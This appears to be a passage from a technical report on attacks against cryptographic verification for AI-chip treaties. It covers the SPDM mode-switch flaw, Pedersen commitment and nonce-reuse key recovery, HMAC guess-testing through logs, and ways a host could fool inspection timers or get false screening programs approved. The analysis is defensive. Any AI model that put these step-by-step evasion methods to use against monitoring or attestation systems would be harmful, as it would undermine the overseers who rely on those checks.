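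AI accelerators give the host less control over the report's contents. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes the H100's report as 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as the firmware or a configuration, plus a block identifying the driver and firmware versions. The host can influence these values by loading different firmware or changing the settings, but it cannot choose a hash directly. The report also carries a nonce, which could contain the root of a false log. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results its checking service returns, including whether the nonce in the report matched. That check protects someone who treats the message as a report, but not someone who treats it as a checkpoint.

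Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA chips in one procedure. An inspecting state that relied on such a service would need to know which fields the service checks and which it only passes on.

NVIDIA has separated the uses of at least one key. Gu and colleagues found that earlier versions of its driver used one secret key to authenticate both ordinary commands to a security processor on the chip and commands to erase memory. The latest version they examined uses a separate key for the erase commands. They describe no attack on the earlier arrangement. These are temporary keys shared between the driver and the chip, so they are not used to sign attestation reports.

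Outsiders know much less about the key that does sign the reports. According to NVIDIA's patents, one processor on the chip produces the report, but a company presentation suggests that a different one does. Gu and colleagues could not determine which because NVIDIA does not publish this part of the design, and they consider the difference unimportant for users. It would matter more to an inspecting state, which would want to know every kind of message that the device key can sign. The published descriptions cover the report, which the chip delivers through SPDM, a hardware authentication protocol, but they do not rule out other uses of the key.

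## Switching modes in SPDM, a protocol that authenticates chips

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), the protocol that delivers the H100's attestation reports, had its own cross-protocol flaw. The flaw is the closest documented case to an attack on an AI verification system, because many proposals for such systems also need a chip to prove its identity and firmware to an outsider. The members of DMTF, the standards organisation that publishes SPDM, include Intel, NVIDIA, AMD and Google, as well as the Chinese companies Huawei, Alibaba and Lenovo (Cremers, Dax and Naska, *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, 2023).

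SPDM lets one component check another's identity, request signed measurements of its firmware and set up an encrypted session with it. The component that sends the first message is the requester, and the one that answers is the responder. In a treaty system, the inspecting state's computer would normally be the requester and the device at the host's site the responder. Cremers, Dax and Naska later found that an attacker without any keys could open a session that the responder recorded as mutually authenticated (*Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, 2024).

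### Two ways to open a session

In certificate mode, the two sides start with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which gives them a common secret even if they shared none beforehand. The requester picks a random number a and sends gᵃ. The responder picks b and sends gᵇ, and both can then compute gᵃᵇ. In an example with tiny numbers, where g = 2 and each result is the remainder after division by 11, a = 3 gives 8 and b = 4 gives 5. The requester computes 5³ and the responder 8⁴, and both get 4. The exchange doesn't show either side who the other is, so the responder also signs the messages with the private key from its certificate. The requester has to sign only if the responder requires it.

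Pre-shared-key mode is for devices that cannot handle public-key cryptography or that need a faster start. Both sides already hold the same secret key, which the manufacturer might install, and each proves its identity by showing that it knows this key. A third mode works like certificate mode, except that the two sides hold each other's public keys instead of certificates.

Certificate mode and pre-shared-key mode both turn their starting secret S into session keys in the same way:

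handshake secret = HMAC(salt, S)

requester's secret = HKDF(handshake secret, "req", messages so far)

finished key = HKDF(requester's secret, "finished")

HMAC and HKDF are standard functions that use a hash to turn one secret into another. S is gᵃᵇ in certificate mode and the pre-shared key in the other. The requester then uses the finished key to compute a short authentication code over the session's messages, and the responder recomputes the code to check it. A correct code has a different meaning in each mode:

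| | Certificate mode | Pre-shared-key mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening message | KEY_EXCHANGE | PSK_EXCHANGE |
| Final message | FINISH | PSK_FINISH |
| Who can compute the finished key | Anyone who takes part in the exchange | Only a holder of the pre-shared key |
| What a correct code proves | The sender took part in this exchange | The sender is the authorised partner |
| What identifies the requester | A signature, if the responder demands one | The code itself |

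### Finishing in the wrong mode

The attacker needs only a network connection to a responder that supports both modes:

1. The attacker and the device agree on a protocol version and algorithms, which requires no secret.
2. The attacker sends KEY_EXCHANGE with a public value of its own. The device replies with its public value, a signature and a code, and stores the finished key that it derived from gᵃᵇ. The attacker computes the same key.
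3. The next message should be FINISH, and a device that wanted to know its partner would demand a signature in it. The attacker has no registered key to sign with, so it writes a PSK_FINISH message instead and computes the code in it with the finished key from step 2.
4. The attacker encrypts the message with the session's handshake key and sends it.
5. The device decrypts the message, looks up the stored finished key and recomputes the code. The codes match, so the device records that it has completed pre-shared-key mode with a partner who knows the key.

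The code in PSK_FINISH should also cover the PSK_EXCHANGE message and its reply, but neither exists in this session. The attacker leaves their places empty, and the device does the same when it recomputes the code.

The attacker now has an encrypted session with the device and whatever rights the device gives its authorised partner. The attacker hasn't learned the pre-shared key or the device's private key, and can't read the device's sessions with anybody else.

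### Shared state instead of a shared key

The two modes use different long-term keys. The device signed with its certificate key in step 2, as it should, and never used the pre-shared key. An auditor who checked that each long-term key in the device had only one purpose would have found nothing wrong.

The modes stored the current session's keys in the same memory. Certificate mode put a finished key there, and the code for PSK_FINISH used it without checking where it came from. In DROWN and the payment card attack, a device applies a secret that the attacker does not know. Here the attacker knows the key because they helped create it, and the device wrongly accepts knowledge of that key as authentication.

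Better labels in the key derivation would not have helped either, because the device did not derive any keys for pre-shared-key mode and instead reused the ones it had. Cremers and colleagues point out that each mode's keys already depend on the messages exchanged, which always differ between modes, so a key derived in one mode should never equal a key derived in another.

So a rule that each key serves one purpose has to cover temporary keys too, and the device has to keep track of what each one proves. The risk also grows with the number of message types a device accepts mid-session, even if no two of its protocols share a long-term key.

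### Why the earlier proofs missed it

Cremers and colleagues had already analysed SPDM in their 2023 paper, using Tamarin, the program that found the attack on APG.2 and APG.3. SPDM was too large to analyse in one piece, so they built four models: one for attestation and one for each of the three session modes. Tamarin proved the main security properties in all four. Each proof was correct for a device that supported only the mode in that model.

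For the later paper, Cremers and colleagues put all the modes into one model. It has 71 rules, each describing a step a participant can take from a given state, and 42 lemmas, which are statements for Tamarin to check. The earlier models had between 22 and 41 rules. Their longest proof took 53 steps, while the longest in the combined model took 261. The researchers expected the combination to be secure but hard to prove secure. General theorems about combining secure protocols did not apply, because the modes share keys and other state.

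The researchers found the attack while guiding Tamarin's proof of mutual authentication by hand, when one branch produced a counterexample. In an automatic search, the program got stuck in other branches and had not found the attack after four hours. The researchers then asked a narrower question, whether a device can answer KEY_EXCHANGE and later accept PSK_FINISH in the same session if nobody has stolen a key and no honest requester has started the protocol. With that question, Tamarin reconstructs the attack automatically.

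Cremers and colleagues found the attack partly because they wrote each step as a separate rule, with the conditions that the standard gave for it. The standard did not require PSK_EXCHANGE to come before PSK_FINISH. A natural alternative is to write each mode as a small program that receives PSK_EXCHANGE, replies, and then waits for PSK_FINISH. In that model PSK_FINISH can only follow PSK_EXCHANGE, so the attack cannot occur and the proof succeeds. Cremers and colleagues suggest that other researchers check whether published proofs for payment cards, Bluetooth and mobile networks rely on the same hidden assumption.

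The whole project took three to four months of work for one person, and proving the main properties takes a computer less than three hours. That is a small effort for a treaty. But Tamarin models the cryptography as perfect, so a proof of this kind would not reveal a padding oracle like the one in DROWN or a timing leak like the one Kario measured.

### The reference software and the fix

DMTF publishes a free implementation of SPDM called libspdm, which manufacturers are likely to use or imitate. Cremers and colleagues tested the attack on version 2.3.1, from January 2023, and confirmed that the flaw went back to version 1.0.0, from 2021. They built the attacker from libspdm's requester code by replacing the call that sends FINISH with the one that sends PSK_FINISH. The unchanged responder accepted the session. They ran both sides in an emulator and did not test a commercial chip. Only one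 of the other implementations they could obtain supported pre-shared keys. It was written in Rust and was also vulnerable.

DMTF registered the flaw with a critical severity score of 9.0 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for the flaw in `tpm2 checkquote`. It affects only devices that support both modes and require mutual authentication, according to *CVE-2023-31127 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database.

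The same entry states that the SPDM specification does not contain the vulnerability, and that the session hashes should have failed to match. Cremers and colleagues disagree, having traced the attack through the text of version 1.2.1 as well as the code. The standard gives the official view some support, because its list of messages for the authentication code in PSK_FINISH marks a few as optional, but not PSK_EXCHANGE. A careful programmer might have rejected a session in which that message was missing. But the specification did not tell programmers to check, and DMTF later changed it. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), version 1.4, requires a responder that receives either final message to check that the matching opening message created the session.

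The fix to libspdm is small. The software already had a yes-or-no variable, mainly for the requester, that recorded whether a session used a pre-shared key. Cremers and colleagues proposed that the responder check it too, and reject PSK_FINISH in a session that began with KEY_EXCHANGE, and FINISH in one that began with PSK_EXCHANGE. After adding this check to the combined model, they used Tamarin to prove authentication and secrecy for all three modes. They would have preferred the device to store the exact mode, because the variable does not distinguish certificates from pre-shared public keys.

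DMTF released the patch about two months after the report. The first sentence of the NVD entry's description calls versions before 2.3.1 vulnerable, but the researchers attacked 2.3.1 itself. Snyk's *Incomplete Internal State Distinction Affecting DMTF/libspdm* (2023) gives 2.3.2 as the first safe version. An inspector who checked a device's firmware against only that first sentence could approve a device running 2.3.1.

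### How SPDM labels its signatures

SPDM has protected its signatures against the confusion between reports and log records since version 1.2, which added a label "to mitigate signature misuse attacks". In version 1.4, the signed data begins with 100 bytes:

- the text `dmtf-spdm-v1.4.*`, four times over, which takes up 64 bytes
- one or more zero bytes, as many as it takes to reach a total of 100
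- the signer's role and the purpose of the signature, such as `responder-key_exchange_rsp signing`

The hash of the session's messages follows the label. The checker builds the label itself, as in Certificate Transparency. Because the label includes the version number, a signature from a version 1.3 session is not valid in version 1.4.

None of this could have stopped the mode switch, because the only signature in the attack is the device's own, made for its proper purpose, and PSK_FINISH contains no signature.

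The label also disappears if two devices fall back to an older version. A device that supports version 1.2 may still talk to one that supports only 1.0 or 1.1, but both must then use only what the older version defines. DMTF's *libspdm* page lists support for every version from 1.0 to 1.4. A treaty that relied on the labels would have to forbid versions 1.0 and 1.1.

### Changes since 2023

Version 1.3, from 2023, gave pre-shared-key sessions a different salt in the key derivation and allowed one device to hold several key pairs. A treaty device could therefore hold separate keys for the manufacturer and the inspecting state. Version 1.4, from May 2025, added post-quantum algorithms, including ML-DSA and ML-KEM. For ML-DSA signatures, the role and purpose also go into a field the algorithm reserves for such labels, so the signature covers them twice.

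DMTF published another set of corrections to version 1.2 in October 2025, which suggests it expects devices to keep using that version. In December 2025 it added a separate authorisation standard. According to *For consideration by TAGPMA*, a mailing-list post that forwards the announcement, this standard lets a device verify that a requester has permission to use protected functions. That could limit what an attacker gains from a falsely authenticated session, if the permission check does not rely on the session's own record of the partner's identity. In February 2026, SPDM became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

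In *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*, De Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues (2026) write that companies including AMD, NVIDIA and Intel are still designing and producing chips that support SPDM. They built an emulated computer that authenticates every PCIe and USB device during start-up, which increased the number of processor instructions in that phase by 13% on average. They tested feasibility and performance overhead, and did not look for new attacks.

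Cremers and colleagues list several weaknesses that remained after the fix. Manufacturers can add their own commands to SPDM, and a badly designed command could break most of the protocol's guarantees. Some devices may save memory by keeping certificates from earlier connections, and a requester could then claim one device's identity while authenticating with another's certificate. Certificates and pre-shared public keys also use the same kind of identifier, which might allow a variant of the mode switch between the two.

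### Counting a vendor session as an inspection

The treaty case below is derived from the SPDM attack and does not appear in any published design. Suppose each AI chip in the host's data centre accepts two kinds of session. The manufacturer's maintenance software uses certificate mode, in which the chip does not authenticate the caller because it only reports faults and version numbers. The inspecting state uses a pre-shared key that it installed before delivery. In case the host refuses inspections, the treaty also gives the chip a timer that slows it to a tenth of its speed if no inspector has connected for 30 days.

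The host owns the servers and can send the chips any message. Once a month it opens a maintenance session with each chip and finishes it with the inspector's final message, so the chip records an inspection and resets its timer. The host can then turn inspectors away indefinitely and keep its chips at full speed. If inspectors have special commands, such as one to pause recording while they calibrate a device, the host can use those too.

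The chip's log would then contain inspections that the inspecting state never made, and that state could find them by comparing the log with its own records. But it sees the log only when it next connects, and the host is keeping it out. Requiring the inspector to sign in certificate mode would not stop the attack if the chip still accepted the other mode's final message. In SPDM, the attacker avoided the same requirement by switching modes.

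As in the calibration attack, attestation would not help, because the chip runs the approved firmware. If both states had based their reviews on the same reference software, they could both have missed the flaw.

SPDM lets a responder that cannot generate random numbers skip the PSK_FINISH step. Skipping it makes the responder immune to the mode switch, but DMTF warns that it also lets an attacker record the opening of a genuine session and replay it. The attacker can't read or write anything in the resulting session, but a chip that reset its timer as soon as a session opened would still treat the replay as an inspection.

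Even in a genuine inspection, an inspector who checks a device's signed report and then opens a pre-shared-key session has no proof that the same device is answering, because the messages that authenticate the session do not cover earlier signatures. If all the network taps at a site had the same pre-shared key, which would simplify installation, the host could let the inspector check the signed report of a tap that had recorded forbidden traffic, then route the session to another tap with a clean log. DMTF advises requesters not to open a pre-shared-key session after receiving a signed response, unless something else ties the two together. Giving each tap its own pre-shared key and registering it alongside that tap's public key would do this.

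## Commitments that share keys or randomness with signatures

Reusing a signing key in a commitment may let the host change a figure after committing to it, or let the inspecting state read a secret before the host opens it. Cankaya's taps avoid this because they commit with plain hashes, which use no secret. But a plain hash does not hide data that is easy to guess. The usual ways to hide such data need a secret number or key, which a designer may be tempted to take from the signing system. No published treaty design does this, so the treaty cases in this section are derived from the mathematics and from failures in other systems.

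### Opening one commitment in two ways

A treaty might cap the total computing power a state uses for training, and the host might want to use Pedersen commitments to prove its total without revealing the figure for each data centre. To commit to a number m, the host picks a random number r and publishes C = gᵐhʳ, where g and h are fixed public elements of a group in which nobody can feasibly compute x from gˣ. The host opens the commitment by revealing m and r. As *OpenVoting* (2019) explains, multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers. The host can therefore publish one commitment per data centre and open only their product.

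For a small example, let g = 2 and h = 13, and replace every result with its remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so adding or subtracting 11 in an exponent doesn't change the result. A host that commits to m = 5 with r = 10 publishes 2⁵ × 13¹⁰, which comes to 6.

For every m from 0 to 10, exactly one r gives the same commitment, 6, so the commitment reveals nothing about m, even to someone with unlimited computing power. But false openings always exist for the same reason, and the scheme is binding only if the host cannot find them. *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) therefore requires that nobody know the number x for which h = gˣ.

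In the example x is 7, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 13. Anyone who knows this can write C as 2 to the power m + 7r. The true opening, m = 5 and r = 10, gives 5 + 70 = 75, which becomes 9 after subtracting 66. The pair m = 3 and r = 4 gives 3 + 28 = 31, which also becomes 9 after subtracting 22. So the host can open its commitment to 5 as a commitment to 3.

The calculation also works backwards. Pedersen proved that anyone with two different openings, (m, r) and (m′, r′), can compute

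x = (m − m′) / (r′ − r).

Here that is 2 / (−6). Adding 11 to the denominator gives 2 / 5, which equals 7 because 5 × 7 = 35 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11. Finding a second opening is therefore as hard as finding x. *Automated Cryptographic Analysis of the Pedersen Commitment Scheme* (2017) gives a computer-checked version of this proof.

A designer who needs a value for h might pick a public key that both states have already registered, since it has exactly the right form. Whoever holds the matching private key then knows x:

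| h is the public half of | Who can open a commitment falsely | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The host's own signing key | The host | Choose a figure after seeing which commitments the inspecting state challenges |
| A tap's device key | Anyone who extracts the key, or kept a copy of it | Change figures that the host committed to long ago |
| The inspector key | The inspecting state, after the host has opened the commitment once | Show a third country a false figure that fits the host's commitment |

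Someone who steals a signing key x can normally only sign new statements, but if h is the public half of that key, they can also open commitments made years before the theft to different values. An inspecting state that has stolen x must still wait for one true opening of a commitment C before it can do this, because finding an opening from C alone requires computing the discrete logarithm of C, and knowing x does not make that easier.

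If the inspecting state holds x, the host can also benefit, because it can claim that the inspecting state forged a true but damaging opening. A third country that sees two valid openings cannot tell who altered the figure. Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo (1996), in *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications*, used this effect deliberately. In one of their examples, a voting centre wants to convince a voter that it counted her vote, without giving her a proof that she could be forced to show to somebody else. The proof uses a commitment based on the voter's own public key, so she knows that she didn't fake it, but nobody else can be sure. Two states might want the same property for a confidential disclosure, but not for evidence that they may have to show to other countries.

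### A voting system with known exponents

A Swiss internet voting system had this weakness without reusing any key. *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) examines the code that Swiss Post and the company Scytl had released for review. Several servers shuffled the encrypted votes in turn, and each had to prove that it had not replaced any. The proof used Pedersen commitments with many elements in place of g and h. The code created each element by raising a generator to a random exponent, so every server calculated the secret x for its own commitments. The commitments were binding only if the server then erased the exponents.

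Lewis and colleagues produced proofs that passed verification even though the votes had been changed. One method required the random numbers that voters' computers had used for encryption. Another did not need those numbers, but could add votes for a candidate only if the system encoded that candidate in a particular way. They found no sign that anyone had introduced the flaw on purpose.

*How not to prove your election outcome*, a later paper by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, reports that Switzerland did not use the system in its May 2019 referendum or its October 2019 federal elections because of this and other flaws. The software contained code for generating the elements properly but did not call it, and as far as the researchers know, no official audit had noticed this. Scytl's security proof assumed that the shuffle proofs were sound.

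Haines and colleagues found the same mistake in the elliptic-curve part of another voting library and in two research prototypes. They suggest that the word "independent" is one cause. Cryptographers call elements independent when nobody knows the exponent linking them, but a programmer may take the word in its statistical sense and choose the elements at random.

The remedy is to derive each element from the hash of a public text, such as the name of the election. Nobody then knows the exponents, and anyone can check the calculation by repeating it. Using the product of two states' public keys as h is unsafe if one state publishes its key after seeing the other's, even though neither knows the other's private key. If the first publishes 13 in the small example, the second can publish 18. The product, 234, leaves a remainder of 4, which is 2², so the second state knows that x is 2.

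### Why an oracle does not give a second opening

Being able to make a device use its key is much weaker than knowing the key. Suppose h is a tap's public key and the host can get the tap to sign any message. If those signatures helped the host find a second opening, the host could compute the private key x from the two openings and then sign anything itself, which would break the signature scheme. *Schnorr Signatures for secp256k1* (Wuille, Nick and Ruffing, 2020), the Bitcoin standard for these signatures, notes that they are provably secure against an attacker who can request signatures on chosen messages. The proof uses the random-oracle model and assumes that discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

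A device that uses its secret key x to agree on session keys may act as a Diffie–Hellman oracle, which takes a group element A from the attacker and returns Aˣ. This does not give the attacker a second opening of a commitment either, since nobody knows a feasible way to compute x from such answers on a standard 256-bit curve.

However, the device has to check that A belongs to the right group. In the small example, 22 is not a power of 2. If the device raises it to the secret power x anyway, it returns 22 when x is odd and 1 when x is even, which reveals one bit of the key. Other groups have many more such elements, and an attacker can combine the results to recover all of x.

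### When a commitment and a signature use the same random number

Reusing a random number can reveal the signing key, even if nobody knows the exponent that links g and h. Every Schnorr signature contains s = k + ex, where x is the signing key, k is the signer's secret random number, or nonce, and e is a hash. Anyone who learns k can calculate x = (s − k) / e, because s and e are public. If k is also the r of a commitment, opening the commitment reveals k. In the same group, with r = 4, e = 3 and s = 3, x = (3 − 4) / 3 = −1 / 3. Modulo 11, −1 equals 10, and 10 / 3 is 7 because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 10.

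Randomly chosen nonces would almost never coincide, but many devices compute theirs from the private key and the message, so that a bad random number generator cannot do any harm. According to the mailing-list message *Ed25519 / EdDSA key leakage due to fragility in recommended nonce procedure*, these calculations commonly leave out the name of the signature scheme. A device that signs the same message under two schemes with one key may therefore use the same nonce in both, and anyone who has both signatures can then calculate the key. Wuille and colleagues warn that this can happen between Schnorr and EC-DSA signatures, and recommend against using a private key in more than one signing scheme. Essential Cardano's *insecurity of secret key re usage* gives the same warning about Ed25519 signatures and verifiable random functions, which produce random-looking numbers with a proof that the key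 holder computed them correctly.

The security firm Zellic found a similar mistake in Babylon, a blockchain project. Zellic's *Nonce reuse in adaptor signatures allows recovering signing key* concerns adaptor signatures, which only the holder of another key can complete. The software computed the nonce from the signing key and the message, but not the other key. When it signed one message for two recipients, it often used the same nonce, and an attacker could then compute the signing key from the two values of s. In Zellic's tests, one pair of signatures revealed the key about a third of the time, and ten pairs almost always did. Zellic also recovered a key from the output of a query for Bitcoin delegations. Babylon has since fixed the code.

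In a treaty system, the tap might calculate each site's monthly figure, commit to it, and give the host m and r so that the host can open the commitment later. It might also sign the figure for the host's archive. If the tap used the same routine to derive both r and the signature's nonce from its key and the figure, the two would be equal. The host could then calculate the tap's private key from the first figure's r and signature, before anyone opened the commitment, and use the key to sign checkpoints for a false log on its own computers.

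The inspecting state would learn the key too, once it received both an opening and the matching signature. Opening only the total would not prevent this. If the host opens the product of several commitments, it reveals the sum of their r values, and

sum of s = sum of r + x × (sum of e).

The inspecting state knows everything in this equation except x.

Some protocols deliberately use a commitment's random number as a key. In *Coloured Ring Confidential Transactions* (2018), a design for private payments, a payer commits to a transaction's input and output amounts. If 5 goes in and 3 and 2 come out, dividing the first commitment by the other two leaves hʳ, where r combines the three random numbers. The payer can sign with r as the private key only if the amounts cancel, so the signature proves that they balance without revealing them. A host could prove in the same way that its data centres'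 figures add up to a declared total. The method is safe as long as the signature uses a fresh nonce and nobody reveals all three random numbers.

### Testing guesses through a log

A device could also hide guessable values with a keyed hash such as HMAC, which takes a secret key K as well as the data. The device publishes HMAC(K, m) as its commitment to m. The inspecting state cannot test guesses on its own computers because it does not have K, and the device does not need to store a random number for every commitment. To check an opening, the states could load K into the computers in the sealed environment.

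This works if the device uses K for nothing else. But keyed hashes are also a standard way to protect log entries against alteration, so the device might publish HMAC(K, entry) next to each entry. Anyone who can choose the text of an entry can then get the HMAC of any string under K.

Suppose the host commits to the number of server racks it has assigned to a secret project, written as four digits from 0001 to 1000. Inspectors may leave a short note in the device's log, and the device shows them the code for each note so they can confirm it was recorded. An inspector enters 0001, then 0002, and so on, until a code matches the commitment and reveals the number. This takes at most 1,000 requests and about 500 on average, or far fewer if the inspecting state has narrowed the range from the site's power use.

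The key was meant to stop the inspecting state from testing guesses, which a plain hash would allow. The log lets it test guesses again, though at one request per guess. The host could later find hundreds of notes in the log containing only a number, but the inspecting state would already have its answer.

The attack would fail if every log entry began with the time or an entry number, because no entry would then equal the committed string. A designer who added the time for another reason might not realise that it protected the commitments, and could remove it in a later version. Even with these prefixes, the inspecting state could see without any requests that an assignment had not changed since last month, because the same committed number always gives the same code.

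### A signature that is also a secret

With some signature schemes, signing the same message twice gives the same signature. A program can use such a signature as a secret without storing it, because it can request the signature again when needed. Other programs can request it too, which would expose the secret.

Bicakci, Varli and colleagues (2026), in *QES-Backed Virtual FIDO2 Authenticators*, describe this problem in their own design. FIDO2 is a standard that replaces passwords with private keys, which usually stay on one device. The design is meant to let people use their login keys on several devices without trusting a cloud company to protect them. The software encrypts the login keys with a master key and stores the encrypted copies online. It has the user's electronic-signature token, a small device with a PIN, sign the hash of a fixed text, and derives the master key from the signature.

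An attacker can recover the master key in a few steps:

1. A malicious program asks the token to sign the hash of the same fixed text, and presents the request as part of signing a document or logging in.
2. The user sees the familiar PIN window and approves.
3. The program receives the same signature as the login software would, and derives the master key from it.
4. The attacker decrypts every login key in the online copy, without using the token again.

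The token's private key never leaves it. Bicakci and colleagues consider the weakness fundamental to any design that derives the master key directly from a raw signature on a fixed label. They built this version, and each signature on the token took 42 milliseconds on average.

They also propose a stronger version, analysed but not built, that combines the signature with a second value. The software gets this value by running a protocol with a server. The value depends on the user's PIN and on a key that only the server has, but the server doesn't learn the PIN. An attacker who steals a signature must still guess the PIN by querying the server, which can limit the number of attempts. The drawback is that the user depends on a server that holds a secret.

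If the two states use the coin flip described earlier to pick which records the inspecting state checks, this mistake could let the host choose them. A designer might have the inspecting state's device take its number from a deterministic signature on a text such as "flip 12". The host can then check the signature afterwards and confirm that the device did not pick a convenient number.

But if the same key also signs maintenance notes and the host can write one, the host can submit the text "flip 12" as a note before the flip and receive the signature that will determine the device's number. Suppose that number is 412 and the two numbers are added to select one of 1,000 records. A host that wants record 37 commits to 625, because the sum, 1,037, wraps round to 37. The host could steer every check towards a harmless record.

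### Signing a salted hash with the device key

A simpler commitment avoids all these problems. The device hashes the data m with a fresh random salt r, as described in the first section, and signs the result, c, with the device key. *On the (In)security of optimized Stern-like signature schemes* (2024) describes this construction, without the signature, as hiding and binding if the salt is long enough. The host needs a new salt for each commitment, because opening one reveals its salt, and the inspecting state could then test guesses about the data in any other commitment that used it.

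The commitment's binding and hiding properties do not depend on the device key. Someone who steals the key, or can get the device to sign anything, still cannot find different data that fits the commitment c, and learns nothing about the committed data m. The signature should cover c and not m, because anyone with a signature on m could test guesses at the data by checking whether the signature verifies.

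If the host can get the device key to sign a hash of its choice, it can replace the first commitment with a second one, though it can't change what the first contains. Both would carry valid signatures, and the host could open the second. The inspecting state can detect the switch only if it received the first commitment or has some other record of it. A signed c may also be accepted as a different kind of statement, as a log record was accepted as an attestation report in the earlier example.

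The host can also use the excuse that it lost a salt, because without the salt even the true data does not match the hash. A treaty would have to count a missing salt as a failed challenge, as Cankaya's draft does for missing data.

The states would also have to decide who chooses the salts. If the inspecting state's tap chooses them, it can use them to smuggle out the host's secrets. The tap tries about a million salts until the first 20 bits of c match 20 bits of stolen data, then publishes c as usual. The host recomputes the hash with that salt and finds nothing wrong. A million commitments would carry 2.5 megabytes out of the site. Cankaya kept timestamps out of the tap's messages because of the same risk.

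If the host supplies the salts, the tap makes no choices when it computes c, and the commitments remain binding because the host still cannot find two inputs with the same hash. The signature can leak data in the same way if the tap chooses its own nonces. Wuille and colleagues describe a defence against a compromised device that tries to leak its key through its nonces. A second device contributes randomness, and the signer has to prove that it used that randomness. In a treaty system, the host could supply the second device.

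## Inspector keys, and when a state would steal a key instead

The inspector key is kept in a guarded building abroad, but the host can attack it too, because an inspection system constantly requires the inspecting state to sign things. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, so software would have to sign with the key without anyone reading the messages. The treaty cases below combine Cankaya's draft with the attacks already described, and no published treaty design contains these cases.

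### Signing a challenge and approving a program

Suppose the inspector key always signs a bare 32-byte hash, whatever the purpose. To examine a record, the inspecting state issues a challenge by signing the record's hash. If the record passes, the state signs the same hash again as a receipt, and the host may delete the stored data. The receipt is indistinguishable from the challenge, so when a challenge arrives for a forbidden record, the host can delete the data and present the challenge as its receipt. The inspecting state knows from its own files that it never cleared the record, but a third country sees only a valid signature.

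The host could gain more from an approval of evaluation code, which both states must sign in Cankaya's draft. It could get a program of its own approved as follows:

1. The host writes a screening program that reports every workload as compliant.
2. It makes many working copies that differ only in a comment, so each has a different hash. It sends them through a tapped link as file transfers and arranges the packets so that the tap hashes each copy as one group.
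3. The inspecting state picks random hashes to challenge. Sooner or later it picks one of these and signs it.
4. The host adds its own signature to that copy and submits it as approved code.

If one record in 1,000 is such a copy, the sampling formula from the first section gives a 95% probability that 3,000 random challenges will include at least one, which here helps the host. Both states' computers then run the program and get the same verdict, so duplicate computation, which protects against a dishonest machine, doesn't reveal the dishonest program. The host does have to hand over the copy when the state challenges it, so the plan could be discovered if the computers in the sealed environment check for unapproved screening programs.

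Attacking countersigned log checkpoints could be quicker. If the host keeps the log and the inspecting state countersigns any root it receives, the host can send the program's hash as the root and get the program approved the same day. The inspecting state would refuse if it checked that each new root extended the previous log. If the checkpoint must also carry the tap's signature, the host first has to get the tap to sign the program's hash. The calibration attack would achieve this, so a badly used device key could help the host misuse the inspector key.

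### One inspector key for many sites, treaties and years

Suppose a treaty body uses one inspector key to check 40 data centres in four countries. An approval that a host obtains at the most carelessly run site is valid at the other 39, and the host could pass it to an ally.

Two treaties can interfere with each other even if nobody forges anything. A state might agree with one partner on a short evaluation program that only checks whether a model is registered, and with a rival on a much stricter one. If the state signs both programs with the same key, and the signature covers only the program, the rival can add its own signature to the short program and run it in its data centres instead of the stricter one.

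Old approvals cause the same problem within a single treaty. If the states discover in the third year that the first evaluation program misses a way of hiding training runs, the host can keep submitting that program because both signatures on it are still valid. A key that lasts for years also gives slow attacks more time. If the inspector key also decrypts reports, a host that sends one query a minute can make about 2.6 million queries in five years. Bleichenbacher's attack takes about a million for a 1024-bit key.

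*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a similar problem that AMD faced with old firmware. AMD's early server processors signed attestation reports with a key that never changed. An attacker could install an old, faulty version of the firmware, extract the key and forge reports for any later version. In newer processors, the key depends on the firmware version. The chip hashes a secret repeatedly, more times for older versions, and gives the firmware only the result for its own version. Version 9 therefore receives version 10's value hashed once more, and cannot reverse the hash to get version 10's key.

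### A precedent from nuclear arms control

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades studying how two states that expect each other to cheat could both trust the same monitoring data. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, assumes that the monitoring instrument works and considers only what a party could do to the data, such as forging, changing or resending it.

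The solution is to chain several authentication systems together. In a simple version, the host, the inspecting state and a third country each install their own signing device next to the instrument, and every reading passes through all three. Each party has to trust only its own device, and nobody has to keep the data secret from anyone else. Forging a reading would require all three to collude. A single party, such as the host, also couldn't discredit a reading by publishing its own key and claiming that anybody could have made the signatures, because the other two signatures would still be convincing. This would settle the disputes in earlier sections in which a host blamed the inspecting state for a damaging record.

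Chaining makes stealing keys much harder, because a host that has one foreign key still needs the other. It protects less against misuse of the keys. If both foreign devices answer the same kind of request, the host can send each the hash of a false checkpoint as a test value and collect both signatures.

Simmons was concerned with data going out to the monitor, but remote equipment, such as a network tap or a seismometer that detects nuclear tests, also has to receive commands. With public-key signatures, the device holds the private key for data and the inspecting state holds the one for commands, so signed data can't pass as a command as long as the device accepts commands only under the inspector key. A cheaper system might authenticate both directions with one secret key that both ends hold. If the host can write an entry in the device's log, it could then write one that reads as an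 order to pause recording, copy the authentication code that the device attaches to it, and send both back as if they were a command from the inspecting state.

### Stealing the device key

A sceptic could object that none of this matters much for the device key, because the host has the device in its own building and could extract the key and sign whatever it likes. Since 2025, researchers have shown that such attacks on server processors can be cheap.

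Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attacked processors that encrypt their memory for confidential computing. On these processors, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. The researchers put a small board between the processor and its memory and watched for repeated values while the processor signed. The repeats revealed the signature's secret random number, and with it the signing key, as in the nonce failures of the previous section. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

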